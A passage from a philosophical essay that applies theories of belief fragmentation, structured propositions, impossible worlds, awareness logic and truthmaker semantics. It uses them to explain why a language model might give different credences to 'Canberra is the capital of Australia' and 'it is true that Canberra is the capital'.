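David Lewis had already divided belief in a similar way in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). Elga and Rayo adapt a case from it in *Fragmentation and information access* (2019). Whenever Andy walks to Leicester Square, he treats Charing Cross Road as running east to west, and whenever he goes there by train, he treats it as running north to south. Calling him uncertain about the road would be misleading, since an uncertain person would hesitate. Saying that he believes both things leaves out which belief he uses on which journey, and another traveller with the same two beliefs might use them the other way round.

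Sometimes one compartment merely lacks information that another contains. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Many people who can spell "dreamt" have trouble answering. They have the information they need and can use it to write the word or to confirm that it ends in "mt", but not to find the word from its ending.

Elga and Rayo represent such a believer with an access table. Each row pairs a kind of situation with the information available in it. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) develops the version with degrees of belief into a theory of decision. In this version, the information in each row is a probability function over possible worlds. A person in situation c should choose whatever has the highest expected value according to that row's function, P_c. Someone whose table has only one row is an ordinary coherent believer.

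One could instead keep a single set of credences and let it violate the laws of probability. But not every violation is excusable. Nobody who understands "and" should be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. So we would like to require credences to respect obvious entailments without requiring them to respect remote ones, and Elga and Rayo show that no single set of credences can meet that requirement. Respecting the entailment from A to B means giving B at least as much credence as A. If A₁ obviously entails A₂, A₂ obviously entails A₃, and so on, then

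q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

and q(A₁) cannot exceed q(Aₙ), even if it takes a long proof to get from A₁ to Aₙ. With several probability functions, a believer can respect each obvious step in some row or other without respecting all of them in any one row.

A single incoherent set also causes trouble when the believer has to act. The bet on Canberra that is worth taking only above a credence of 0.80 would be good for the model if we describe it as a bet on p and bad if we describe it as a bet on Tp. The theory therefore needs a further rule to decide which description counts. In an access table, the situation selects the row, and the row gives the bet one value.

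### An access table for Canberra

The table below applies the idea to the running example. All the entries are invented, and the third row adds to the original case.

| Kind of prompt | Information available | Credence that Canberra is the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Atlases and encyclopedias name Canberra | 0.90 |
| "Is it true that" question | The same, and that people often ask this about errors | 0.70 |
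| Quiz on popular misconceptions | Most items are false, and many people get this capital wrong | 0.10 |

Each row is a probability function over possible worlds, so p and Tp have the same credence within a row. The mismatch of 0.20 is between the first row and the second. The model is less confident that Canberra is the capital when it receives the second kind of prompt, but it does not doubt that if Canberra is the capital, then it is true that Canberra is the capital.

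With a threshold of 0.8, the model believes p when someone asks a plain question, but in the quiz, shown in the third row, it believes the negation of p with a credence of 0.90. No row contains a contradiction, since the credences in p and its negation are 0.90 and 0.10 in the first row and 0.10 and 0.90 in the third. A single body of belief that included both p and its negation would be compatible with no possible world, and anyone who held it would believe everything. Here the model believes p in some circumstances and its negation in others, but it never believes their conjunction.

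On this account, the original mismatch between 0.90 and 0.70 would show that confidence in one proposition depends on the circumstances, rather than that closure fails. In every row where the model believes p, it also believes Tp. Fragmentation allows closure to fail only where the premises come from different rows. For example, someone might believe in one row that it is raining, and in another that the match will be cancelled if it rains, but never conclude that the match will be cancelled.

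What such a model believes overall is less clear. Stalnaker counted a person as believing anything included in at least one of their belief states. By that rule, the model in the table believes both that Canberra is the capital and that it is not. If a belief had to appear in every row, the model would believe neither. Elga and Rayo reject both rules, because someone stuck on the "mt" puzzle is still confident that "dreamt" is a word. They attribute a belief when the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with it. A model that planned journeys, wrote essays and answered most questions on the assumption that Canberra is the capital would then believe that it is, despite hesitating over one form of question. This seems right, but it is vague about how much behaviour is enough.

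### A step too short to miss

Elga and Rayo require a competent reasoner to apply "and", "or" and "not" correctly only to the sentences she is attending to. They can state this requirement because their probability functions also cover worlds where people use words differently, so a row may give different credences to two sentences that express the same proposition. So Frege could understand every simple feature of his logical system and still not notice that it was inconsistent until he read Bertrand Russell's letter.

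A similar requirement would be natural for "it is true that": anyone attending to both p and Tp should give the two sentences the same credence. Someone who attends to Tp is nearly always attending to p, since p is the rest of the sentence. Elga and Rayo allow that people can attend to a whole without attending to its parts, as with a forest and its trees, but a four-word prefix does little to obscure p. If the model satisfies the added requirement, the drop to 0.70 is again a drop in its confidence about Canberra.

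Reflecting on logic would not remove that drop. Elga and Rayo treat logical thought as a sequence of moves from one situation to the next. In their example, John Watson considers a bet on a complicated sentence and attends to its parts in turn. Each step makes a new piece of logical information available to all his rows, until he sees that the sentence is a contradiction. If a model learned in this way that p and Tp have the same truth value, neither row would change, because both already respect the equivalence. A prompt containing both questions would have its own row. The theory does not determine what credence that row should contain, but it should be the same for p and Tp.

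The best-known difficulties with fragmentation concern longer inferences. Bjerring and Tang object that omniscience returns inside each fragment. If a fragment contains the premises of a long proof and the few simple rules the proof uses, it must also contain the conclusion. Schwarz notes that people can often combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but fail with seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. Neither objection applies to a step from one premise to an equivalent conclusion. But Schwarz also suggests that failures of access can come from how a mind stores information, for example when it has to convert the information into another format or has indexed it badly. Another article, *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, also distinguishes fragmentation from another approach to limited access. A language model could therefore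 have trouble retrieving a fact in response to one wording without having two bodies of belief.

### When a row earns its place

An access table can fit any behaviour if each prompt may have its own row. Suppose a model gave answers of 0.90, 0.70, 0.43 and 0.88 to four versions of the Canberra question. A table with four rows would match them perfectly, but only by listing the answers again. Norby makes a broader criticism in *Against fragmentation*. Philosophers divide belief into fragments in the hope of describing people more accurately and explaining more of what they do. Norby argues that they achieve neither, because the term "fragment", as they commonly use it, does not refer to anything psychological.

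Elga and Rayo accept that rows drawn too finely would only give a list. They want rows fine enough to account for as much of a believer's rational behaviour as possible, and coarse enough to describe it systematically. They do not claim that the rows correspond to parts of a mind, and they suggest that the same table could be used for two alien species with radically different mental architectures. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, are less neutral and treat the structure of stored information as a question that any complete account of the mind's architecture must address. Because Elga and Rayo are neutral about architecture, they can concede much of Norby's point about psychology. The charge that fragments explain nothing is more serious, and the way to answer it is to predict behaviour that the rows were not drawn to fit.

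The compartment explanation does make such predictions for the Canberra table. Suppose the model treats only Canberra and Sydney as candidates, and gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 when asked plainly. If "is it true that" questions activate a separate, coherent body of belief with 0.70 for Canberra, the model should give the remaining 0.30 to "Is it true that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" If the model instead has a general habit of answering such questions cautiously, its probability for Sydney should fall to about 0.03, because the offset of −1.35 on the logit scale that lowers 0.90 to 0.70 also applies to 0.10.

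A defender of fragmentation could respond to a figure of 0.03 by giving the Sydney question its own row, but that would move the account back towards a mere list. Keeping a single row for all such questions lets the defender test that row on related ones, such as whether it is true that Australia's parliament sits in Canberra.

For highly capable models, there is some evidence that a few rows go a long way. Smolin and Wilder tested whether a pattern in a model's decisions carried over to instructions of a kind they had left out when fitting it. They used a stricter formula, in which all the prompts share α and β and differ only in the threshold τ that the instructions imply:

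logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β(logit(z) − logit(τ))

They fitted this to two of their three ways of setting a threshold (stated probabilities, bets and costs of error) and predicted decisions under the third. They did the same with three subject areas. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in decisions. Weaker models did significantly worse. Separate rows for bets and stated thresholds would therefore add little for the strongest models. The experiment does not settle whether truth questions need a row, but given these results, anyone who wants to add one has to show that it is needed.

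### Belief relative to a question

Seth Yalcin's theory of belief suggests a less arbitrary way to draw the rows. As Elga and Rayo summarise it, a person believes something only relative to a question, and a question is a partition of the possible worlds, which means a division into groups with each world in exactly one group. "Which city is the capital of Australia?" puts the worlds where Canberra is the capital in one group, those where Sydney is the capital in another, and so on.

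Relative to that question, a person can believe only propositions made up of whole groups, such as "it is Canberra or Sydney". "Canberra is the capital or it is raining in Canberra" follows from p, but it splits the Sydney group because it is true only in those Sydney worlds where it is raining in Canberra. A person can therefore believe p relative to the question about capitals without believing this consequence.

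Partitions block closure under implication in this case, but they do not separate p from Tp. The two are true in the same worlds, so if p is true throughout some groups of a partition and false throughout the rest, so is Tp. The questions "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and "Is it true that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" give the same partition, with one group of worlds for "yes" and one for "no". Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, find the same limit in theories of intention that represent a decision problem as a partition. These theories avoid closure under implication but still imply unwanted cases of closure under equivalence.

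On an account like Yalcin's, the two answers could differ only if the second wording raised a different question in practice, perhaps which popular beliefs about Australia are mistaken. This is plausible, given how people use the phrase. If it does, stating the intended question in both prompts ("I am labelling a map and need the capital") should make the two answers match.

### The model, the conversation and the persona

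Closure and fragmentation are properties of a single believer, but with language models it is not obvious what that believer is. Smolin and Wilder list three candidates from earlier work: the trained model with its fixed weights, an instance (the model together with the text of one conversation), and something in between, such as the model while it adopts a particular persona.

If the trained model is the believer, the Canberra mismatch has the form that Stalnaker described. The weights do not change between conversations, so the model has both dispositions all the time, and different prompts bring them out. But if each conversation has its own believer, confidence of 0.90 in one conversation and 0.70 in another is a disagreement between two believers. Neither has failed to draw a conclusion, and no closure principle connects them. To find non-closure, a researcher would have to ask both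 questions in one conversation. Repeated sampling would poll many believers instead of measuring one, so ninety "yes" answers from a hundred conversations would mean that ninety of a hundred believers answered "yes".

If the persona is the believer, whether two conversations share a believer depends on how they begin. A mismatch could be a fault in the believer if the model acts as the same travel agent in both, but it would be a disagreement between two believers if the model acts as a travel agent in one and a fact-checker in the other. If the words "is it true that" were enough to turn the travel agent into a fact-checker, the mismatch would be a disagreement even though nobody had asked for a change of role.

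Smolin and Wilder's results do not single out one of the three. In their experiment with separate passages of reasoning, they also used answers given after one passage to predict answers given after the same passage or a different one. Predictions across passages usually had some success, which suggests that instances of one model share many beliefs. Predictions within a passage were generally better, sometimes substantially. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it will sometimes be useful to distinguish an instance's beliefs from those of the underlying model.

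However, treating two fresh conversations as separate believers does little to explain the mismatch when each contains only one question. Both start with the same weights and no earlier text. If the researcher had swapped the questions, the first conversation would have produced 0.70 and the second 0.90. Elga and Rayo make a similar argument against the view that a belief simply appears when someone asks the right question. They argue that the believer's prior state has to explain why that question produces the belief. Both conversations here start in the same state, which includes both dispositions, so the two supposed believers would have the same access table.

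If the question were part of the believer, as one could reply, the believer would exist only once the text was in place. Every new message would then create a new believer, and nobody could test whether one believer's answers to two questions are consistent. It is easier to speak of disagreement between conversations that have already diverged, for instance through different passages of reasoning, because their earlier text gives them different grounds for later answers.

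## The case that the two sentences differ in content

Fragmentation treats p and Tp as one proposition and attributes the different credences to separate belief states within the model. On the alternative view, the model has a single belief state, but p and Tp are different propositions, and 0.90 and 0.70 are its credences in them. This view needs a finer theory of content than possible worlds provide, because p and Tp are true in the same worlds. Philosophers have developed several such theories, mostly with harder cases in mind, and they disagree about whether adding only "it is true that" changes the content of a sentence.

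### Propositions with parts

A structured proposition is a content built from parts in a particular order. "Jason loves Patti" and "Patti loves Jason" have the same parts (Jason, Patti and the relation of loving) in a different order, so their contents differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997), the best-known version is probably the one Nathan Salmon and Scott Soames developed in the 1980s. They write a proposition as an ordered list of objects, properties and relations. The negation of a proposition q is the list ⟨NEG, q⟩, where NEG is the function that swaps truth and falsity.

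The Canberra pair fits the same pattern:

p = ⟨capital-of, Canberra, Australia⟩

Tp = ⟨true, p⟩ = ⟨true, ⟨capital-of, Canberra, Australia⟩⟩

The longer list, ⟨true, p⟩, contains truth and the shorter one does not, so these are two propositions, even though ⟨true, p⟩ is true in exactly the worlds where p is. In Fritz's strict formulation of the underlying principle, two sentences express the same proposition only if they have the same syntactic structure and their corresponding parts stand for the same things. "It is true that" adds a layer of structure, so the principle alone implies that p and Tp are different propositions.

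If believing is a relation between a believer and such a proposition, a model can stand in that relation to p and not to Tp, so non-closure is possible. Denial is also possible, because ⟨NEG, ⟨true, p⟩⟩ is another list, and someone can believe both it and p. A model can also have a credence of 0.70 in p and 0.90 in Tp. The theory therefore allows the mismatch in the running example, but it would allow any other mismatch too, and it doesn't explain why a believer who believes p would fail to infer Tp.

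The two sentences may differ in content because believing Tp takes a concept that believing p does not. A child of two can believe that the milk is finished long before she has any concept of truth. This fits Soames's more recent account of propositions, on which believing that an object is red requires predicating redness of it (a mental act he does not try to define) and doing something like endorsing the predication. Believing Tp would then also require predicating truth of the proposition that Canberra is the capital, and the child cannot yet predicate truth of anything. But while William III lacked the concept of nuclear war, a language model does not obviously lack the concept of truth.

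Salmon and Soames also hold that a name contributes only its bearer to a proposition. "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens" and "Samuel Clemens is Samuel Clemens" therefore express the same proposition, which many philosophers find incredible. Most people hear the Canberra pair as repetition and the Twain pair as informative, but the theory implies that the Canberra pair has two contents and the Twain pair only one. If a model affirmed the second Twain sentence but hesitated over the first, a follower of Salmon and Soames could not attribute this to a difference in content and would need another explanation, perhaps the different names. But an explanation that works for different wordings of one content could presumably handle "it is true that" as well, and then the extra proposition would not be needed to explain the model's behavior.

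### Truths about truths

Truth-ascriptions can be repeated. Besides Tp there is TTp, the statement that it is true that it is true that Canberra is the capital, then TTTp, and so on. On the strict principle, these are all different propositions. Suppose the proposition with five truth-ascriptions were the same as the one with three. Their matching parts would have to be the same, so we could remove three truth-ascriptions from each and conclude that p is the same proposition as TTp. But p begins with capital-of and TTp begins with truth, so they are different. The same reasoning works for any two members of the series.

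Anyone who believes p and always infers from a claim that the claim is true therefore has infinitely many beliefs about the capital of Australia. That is not absurd in itself, since most people would also agree to infinitely many statements of the form "n is less than n + 1". A more serious worry is that the model's credence could fall along the series. If each further "it is true that" lowered it by the same 1.35 on the logit scale that takes 0.90 to 0.70, the model's credences in p, Tp, TTp and TTTp would be 0.90, 0.70, 0.38 and 0.14 (invented figures again). With a threshold of 0.8, and assuming that its credences in a statement and its negation sum to 1, the model would believe p and also believe that TTTp is false. On the structured account, the model has four opinions about four different propositions, but it is more natural to suppose that it has trouble with the phrase "it is true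 that".

Paraphrases raise a related difficulty. On the view Jeffrey King defended in 2007, any difference in syntactic structure makes a difference to the proposition expressed, so "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital is Canberra" would probably differ in content. King has since changed his account so that sentences with quite different structures can express the same proposition. Peter Hanks, who identifies propositions with types of act, draws even finer distinctions. For him, predicating eloquence of Hillary Clinton while thinking of her as a former secretary of state is a different proposition from doing so while thinking of her as a former first lady. If contents are this fine-grained, hardly any rewording preserves content, and one could no longer use wording noise as a baseline for deciding whether p and Tp differ by more than wording.

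Hanks also denies that a question and the corresponding statement have a common content. If he is right, "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" does not contain p, and only the model's "yes" introduces it.

### The Russell-Myhill paradox

The strict principle also leads to a contradiction, which Bertrand Russell described in 1903 and John Myhill rediscovered in the 1950s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell-Myhill Paradox* explains that for each class of propositions, there is a proposition that all its members are true. If propositions have parts, the class is a part of this proposition, so different classes give different propositions.

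A proposition that every member of some class is true may itself belong to that class. For example, the proposition that all propositions are true belongs to the class of all propositions. But the proposition that every member of the class containing only p is true is different from p, so it lies outside that class. Let w be the class of all such propositions that lie outside the class they are about, and let r be the proposition that every member of w is true. If r belongs to w, then it lies outside the class it is about, which is w. If r does not belong to w, then it lies outside the class it is about, and so it belongs to w. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

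The trouble arises because there cannot be a separate proposition for each class of propositions. Three propositions form eight classes, including the empty one, and a separate proposition about each class would require eight propositions. Georg Cantor proved that every collection, even an infinite one, has more subclasses than members.

Defenders of structure have replied to the paradox. Bacon (2020), in *A Theory of Structured Propositions*, avoids it by rejecting common assumptions about which properties and relations one can build out of others. He argues that believers in structure had independent reasons to reject these assumptions. Kment, in *Russell-Myhill and Grounding*, argues against the existence assumptions that several versions of the paradox need. His argument draws on ideas about metaphysical grounding, roughly the relation between a fact and the facts in virtue of which it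 holds. He leaves the remaining versions for future work.

The paradox does not directly concern the Canberra example, and someone could escape it by giving up the general principle while still holding that p and Tp differ. But the general principle was the main reason to think they differ. Anyone who restricts the principle to some differences in construction has to argue separately that adding "it is true that" is one of them.

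### Frege and Ramsey on "it is true that"

Frege would have denied that the two sentences differ in content, although he too thought that contents have parts. He called propositions thoughts and held that the thought a sentence expresses depends on the senses of its words and how they fit together. At times he seems to have held that those senses are literally parts of the thought. But in his 1918 essay "Thought", which contains his example about the scent of violets, he remarked that ascribing truth to a thought seems to add nothing to it.

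Frege argued in 1892 that someone who says "the thought that 5 is a prime number is true" tells us no more than someone who says "5 is a prime number". The claim to truth comes from the form of the declarative sentence, which both speakers use. When an actor cries "The castle is on fire!" on stage, that form loses its usual force, and adding "it is true that" does not restore it. *Frege on Truth and the Imperfection of Language* recounts an unpublished note in which Frege wrote that the word "true" seems suited to indicate the essence of logic precisely because it contributes nothing essential to a thought.

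Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, took a similar view in 1927. "It is true that Caesar was murdered", he wrote, means no more than that Caesar was murdered. People add the phrase for emphasis or style, or to mark a statement's place in an argument. A model could learn these habits from human text, and its output could change in response to the phrase without the model assigning it any content.

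A theory of structured propositions can accommodate all this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a defender of such theories may hold that some words contribute nothing to a proposition, and suggests one use of the French word "ne" as a possible example. In "avant qu'il ne parte", which means "before he leaves", the "ne" does not negate anything. If "it is true that" also contributes nothing, then p and Tp are both the list ⟨capital-of, Canberra, Australia⟩. A theory can be fine-grained enough to distinguish one theorem of arithmetic from another and still treat p and Tp as the same proposition.

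The comparison with "ne" has limits, because "true" is sometimes needed. Deleting it from "everything the atlas says is true" does not leave a complete sentence. Ramsey dealt with such cases by generalising over claims. If the atlas says that Canberra is the capital, then Canberra is the capital, and likewise for every other claim. On his account, we need "true" only because English grammar does not let us generalise over whole sentences without some such word. Critics may not accept that this covers every use of "true". But the need for the word in some sentences does not show that it adds anything to the Canberra question, where it seems redundant.

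Max Cresswell's 1985 theory allows both verdicts. He thought that the word "that" in belief reports is ambiguous, so "that Canberra is the capital" sometimes names a set of possible worlds and sometimes a structured entity. He treated negation as a function that takes each set of worlds to the set of all other worlds. On the same pattern, truth would naturally be the function that takes each set to itself. So on the first reading of "that", but not the second, anyone who believes that Canberra is the capital automatically believes that it is true that Canberra is the capital. The theory may accurately describe how people talk about belief, but a researcher still has to decide which kind of belief the numbers 0.90 and 0.70 are supposed to measure.

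### A world where p holds and Tp fails

Another way to get finer contents is to keep treating them as sets of worlds but to include impossible worlds, which are ways that things could not be, such as a way in which 7 is an even number. *Belief in Truthmaker Semantics* (Jago 2024) describes this approach, and *Impossible Worlds* (2019), by Francesco Berto and Jago, treats it at length. Validity still depends only on what is true in the possible worlds, so no valid inference becomes invalid. But a believer's beliefs may leave impossible worlds open, and the believer then need not believe everything that follows from those beliefs.

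The Canberra mismatch requires a world w4 where Canberra is the capital of Australia and it is not true that Canberra is the capital. The following weights are invented.

| World | Weight | p | Tp |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 and w2 (possible, Canberra is the capital) | 0.70 | true | true |
| w3 (possible, Sydney is the capital) | 0.10 | false | false |
| w4 (impossible) | 0.20 | true | false |

The credence in p is 0.70 + 0.20 = 0.90, and the credence in Tp is 0.70. The gap between them equals the weight of worlds where p is true but Tp is not, minus the weight of worlds where Tp is true but p is not. All of these worlds are impossible, so a gap of 0.20 requires the model to give impossible worlds a total weight of at least 0.20, even if other impossible worlds are added.

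Believing p while denying Tp requires much more than non-closure does. For full belief, one open impossible world is enough for non-closure, but if someone believes both p and not-Tp, both must be true in every open world. They are not both true in any possible world, so every open world is impossible. With a threshold of 0.8, the believer has a credence of at least 0.8 in p and at least 0.8 in not-Tp, so the worlds where both are true must have a weight of at least 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The approach therefore permits denial only if the believer gives most of their credence to impossible worlds.

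It is also unclear whether anyone should admit w4. If every collection of sentences describes a world, there are worlds where "Canberra is the capital and it is raining" is true and both halves are false. A believer could then believe any combination of sentences, and citing open worlds would only be a roundabout way of listing beliefs. The obvious remedy is to exclude worlds that break obvious rules of inference. But the inference from p to Tp is about as obvious as any, so w4 would be among the first excluded.

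The rule also can't be limited to obvious inferences, because Elga and Rayo's point about chains of obvious steps applies to worlds too. If open worlds are closed under each obvious step, logical omniscience returns. So a believer who misses a remote consequence must miss a trivial one on the way. Jago compares this with the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, yet removing enough grains does. He thinks some step in the chain fails, but it is never determinate which one. On his view, no one determinately believes one thing and determinately fails to believe another that follows trivially from it.

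Applied to Canberra, this view means that the model cannot determinately believe p and determinately fail to believe Tp. A credence of 0.70 fits this, because it is neither firm belief nor its clear absence. But the view also implies that no experiment could establish a definite case of non-closure over a step this short. Outright denial of Tp would be different. When someone asserts the premises of a simple inference and rejects its conclusion, Jago takes this as evidence that they believe the conclusion is false, though we might instead suspect that they attach an unusual meaning to one of the words, which for Tp would most likely be "true".

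The same doubt applies to w4. In possible worlds, "it is true that" follows a simple rule that fails in w4, so the phrase may not mean the same there. Jago has a general form of this worry in mind when he says in favour of his own theory that "and", "or" and "not" work uniformly in it. Soames raised a broader objection in the 1980s. He argued that sets of worlds face overwhelming difficulties as propositions, even if one adds inconsistent and incomplete worlds, because sentences with very different structures can still have the same set.

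### Belief and awareness

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a more modest change in 1988. They left the possible worlds alone and added a second requirement. A believer implicitly believes whatever is true in every open world, but explicitly believes only those implicit beliefs that they are also aware of. Writing L for implicit belief, A for awareness and B for explicit belief:

Bq holds exactly when Lq and Aq both hold.

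Implicit belief remains closed under logic, so anyone who implicitly believes p also implicitly believes Tp. If they are aware of p but not of Tp, they explicitly believe only p, so their explicit beliefs are not closed under logic. This describes fairly well someone who knows that Canberra is the capital and has never thought about whether that is true. But asking them about Tp makes them aware of it, so they should then believe it explicitly, and this kind of non-closure should disappear when it is tested by asking.

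The theory does no better at explaining the figure of 0.70. Awareness is all or nothing, and in a version of the theory with credences, the underlying worlds would give p and Tp the same credence. We should then expect 0.90 from a language model that is aware of Tp and no opinion from one that is not. The theory also rules out denial, as Hintikka's model does, unless no world is compatible with the implicit beliefs.

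In the simplest version, a believer who is aware of certain basic sentences is thereby aware of everything built from them with logical vocabulary. If "it is true that" counts as logical vocabulary, a believer who is aware of p is also aware of Tp, and non-closure is impossible even before anyone asks.

Jago raises two objections to awareness logic, and both bear on the child who has no concept of truth. In his first example, Anna describes her eye problems in detail to Cath, whom she thinks of as the doctor at the hospital who knows about eyes. Anna does not use the concept "ophthalmologist" when she thinks of her. It still makes sense to say that Anna believes that Cath is an ophthalmologist, although she wouldn't put it like that. Similarly, one could say that the child believes that it is true that the milk is finished, although she wouldn't put it like that either. If so, the child's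 limited vocabulary does not show that there are two beliefs, one of which she lacks.

His second objection is that a rational person can see from the form of the sentence that either babirusas are mammals or they are not, without knowing what a babirusa is. In the basic logic of awareness, being aware of a basic sentence means believing that either it or its negation holds. Anyone who accepts every such statement therefore counts as aware of everything, and awareness no longer filters anything out. A fluent language model will accept statements of this form about almost anything, so the awareness requirement would not block the conclusion that it believes Tp.

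### Truthmakers and topics

Some theories distinguish contents by what they are about. Jago starts from an example by Stephen Yablo, in which you know that you locked the front door. It follows that any evidence to the contrary is misleading, but it seems wrong to say that you therefore know this, since reports of an open door might make you reconsider. Yablo explains this by saying that the conclusion changes the subject from the door to evidence about the door. The question is whether adding "it is true that" to a sentence also changes the subject.

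Jago develops the idea with Kit Fine's truthmaker semantics, which replaces worlds with states. A state is a portion of reality, such as Canberra's being the capital of Australia, and states combine into larger states. A sentence's exact truthmakers are the states that make it true and include nothing irrelevant to its truth. Rain in Canberra can be part of an exact truthmaker for "Canberra is the capital, and either it is raining or it is not", but not of one for p. The two sentences therefore have different contents, although they are true in the same worlds.

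In Jago's account, a believer's whole outlook is a set of states, D, and the believer believes a sentence A when two conditions hold:

- every exact truthmaker for A is part of some state in D;
- every state in D contains an exact truthmaker for A.

These conditions make belief closed under some rules but not others. Someone believes a conjunction exactly when they believe both halves. But someone who believes p need not believe "Canberra is the capital or babirusas are mammals", because a state of babirusas may not be part of any state in D. On this account, p and not-not-p also have the same content, since whatever makes not-p false makes p true. Anyone who believes p therefore believes "it is not the case that Canberra is not the capital", a sentence at least as roundabout as Tp.

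Whether p and Tp differ in content depends on what makes Tp true. The simplest rule is that a state makes Tp true exactly when it makes p true, and makes Tp false exactly when it makes p false. Then p and Tp have the same content, just as p and not-not-p do, so a model cannot believe one without believing the other. It could still believe p and deny Tp, because Jago's believers can have inconsistent beliefs, but it would then believe both p and not-p. Since belief is closed under conjunction, it would also believe the contradiction "p and not-p". That is a serious error to attribute to a model because of its answer to an oddly worded question.

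Alternatively, truth might be a genuine property of propositions. An exact truthmaker for Tp would then combine a truthmaker for p with a further state s, such as the proposition's having that property. Every truthmaker for Tp would contain one for p, and every truthmaker for p would be part of one for Tp. By Jago's conditions, anyone who believes Tp also believes p, but someone who believes p need not believe Tp, because s may not be part of D. This fits the running example, in which the model is less confident of Tp than of p. The view is also testable in a way the structured account is not, since a model that regularly believed Tp without believing p would count against it. But it is hard to say what s could be. If the proposition has the property of being true just because Canberra is the capital, s does not seem to be something additional that a believer could overlook.

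In the topic-based approach of Kubyshkina and Petrolo, a compound statement has the combined topics of the basic statements in it, and operators add nothing. In their models, "not-q", "necessarily q" and even "the agent is ignorant whether q" have the same topic as q. If "it is true that" works like these operators, p and Tp also have the same topic, so anyone who grasps the topic of one grasps the topic of the other. However, the rule for operators is partly a convenience. A statement about somebody's ignorance seems to be about that person as well, so one could reject the rule for ignorance and perhaps for truth.

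If truth added a topic, a believer who failed to grasp that topic could believe p without believing Tp. But these models have one fixed set of topics that the believer grasps. A model without the topic of truth would have no credence in any truth-ascription, including "it is true that 2 + 2 = 4". Denial would again be impossible for a believer with consistent beliefs, because anything believed must be true in every open world.

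### When credence attaches to wordings

On the most fine-grained view, each wording is a separate object of credence, so "Canberra is the capital of Australia", "Australia's capital is Canberra" and "Canberra ist die Hauptstadt Australiens" would be three different things to believe. A mismatch between credences in p and Tp would then be neither surprising nor especially interesting, since we could expect one between any two sentences.

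Assent credence does not show that models believe strings of words rather than anything about the world, even though its formula uses the probabilities of answers to one exact string. People's answers to a questionnaire also depend on its wording, and nobody concludes that what they believe is the questionnaire items themselves. Similarly, a thermometer measures temperature even though its reading depends on where someone puts it.

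Bacon concludes that reports about what people believe are, at best, evidence of structure in representations, not in the things represented. Suppose that Max, who is bad at arithmetic, believes that 117 = 117 but not that 117 = 98 + 19. This is a reason to think that Max's ways of representing the number have structure, since "98 + 19" has parts that "117" lacks. But it doesn't show that the number has those parts, because 98 + 19 is the number 117 and cannot contain 98 as a part unless 117 does. By the same reasoning, different answers about p and Tp are evidence of, at most, a difference in how the model represents a fact about Canberra, and we already knew that it receives two different strings.

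If the objects of belief are wordings, believers can hardly ever agree. A German who says "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who says "Snow is white" believe the same thing, and propositions are meant to be what they share. On the wordings view, the two speakers share no belief, and the same goes for a model's answers to one question in Portuguese and then in English. The view also creates a problem for closure, because what follows from a sentence depends on what it means. A believer with credences in bare strings could violate closure only relative to an interpretation that connects one string with another.

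### Giving a model explicit propositions

Soru (2026) thinks that current language models roughly attach credence to phrasings, and that this limits what they can do. In *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, from September 2026, he proposes giving machines a separate store of propositions, each with an identity that does not depend on wording or language. The store is a knowledge graph, a collection of subject-relation-object statements that use web identifiers in place of words. Each statement carries a credence. German and Portuguese reports of the same accident would then bear on the same belief. New observations would change the credences by Bayes' rule, and another part of the system would represent how actions change the world.

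In such a store the claim about Canberra is a single entry, ⟨Canberra, capital-of, Australia⟩, with a credence of, say, 0.90. This entry looks very much like the structured proposition p, and the designer faces the same choice about Tp. The designer can map both questions to one entry, as Frege and Ramsey would. This removes the mismatch, although the choice between 0.90 and 0.70 for that entry still has to be made. The designer can instead give Tp its own entry, a statement about the first statement, which Soru's preferred data format allows, but then the mismatch remains until someone removes it.

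Soru has a method for removing this incoherence. His central constraint is that if A entails B, the credence in A must not exceed the credence in B. If a vision system gives 0.9 to "this is a cup" and 0.6 to "this is a container", a correcting layer moves both numbers to the nearest values that satisfy the constraint. The same layer would correct the Canberra figures, since p entails Tp and has the higher credence. If "nearest" means the smallest sum of squared changes, both credences become 0.80, the midpoint. These credences are coherent, but the layer would produce them whether the original gap came from two beliefs, one belief and a cautious habit, or the wording. Coherent output from such a system is therefore no evidence about the beliefs of the language model that supplies its numbers.

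In Soru's plan, many of the initial credences would come from small language models, which extract statements from text and assign them output probabilities. He acknowledges that these probabilities vary with phrasing and says that methods for calibrating them must accompany the beliefs. He also lists identity among the unsolved problems, because a system will often be unsure whether two identifiers stand for the same thing. It makes sense to assign a probability to "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" being the same man, since evidence can settle the question, but no similar evidence would settle whether p and Tp are the same proposition.

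Soru supports the proposal with worked illustrations, not experiments. He also makes the much stronger conjecture that language models cannot reach superhuman intelligence without organising knowledge in this way. He says a pure language model would refute this conjecture if its credences stayed coherent under paraphrase and translation and it could combine them across all the cases that a claim covers. The strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study largely kept the same threshold across differently worded decisions, which may be a step towards such a model, though the study did not test translation. Adding "it is true that" to a sentence is a very mild paraphrase, so a model that could not keep its credence steady under that addition would be far from meeting Soru's conditions.

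The table compares the theories on the Canberra pair. The entries that exclude denial are for a believer whose beliefs are compatible with at least one possible world.

| Theory | Do p and Tp differ? | Non-closure | Denial | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured propositions, with truth as a part | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Endless truths about truths, too many distinctions between paraphrases, the Russell-Myhill paradox |
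| Structured propositions, with "it is true that" idle | No | Excluded | Only as belief in p and in not-p | Needs a separate account of "everything the atlas says is true" |
| Impossible worlds | Yes, if w4 counts as a world | Allowed | Allowed, with most confidence on impossible worlds | No clear way to exclude absurd worlds without restoring omniscience |
| Awareness logic | Not in the worlds where they are true, but possibly in awareness | Only until someone asks about Tp | Excluded | Cannot explain a credence of 0.70 |
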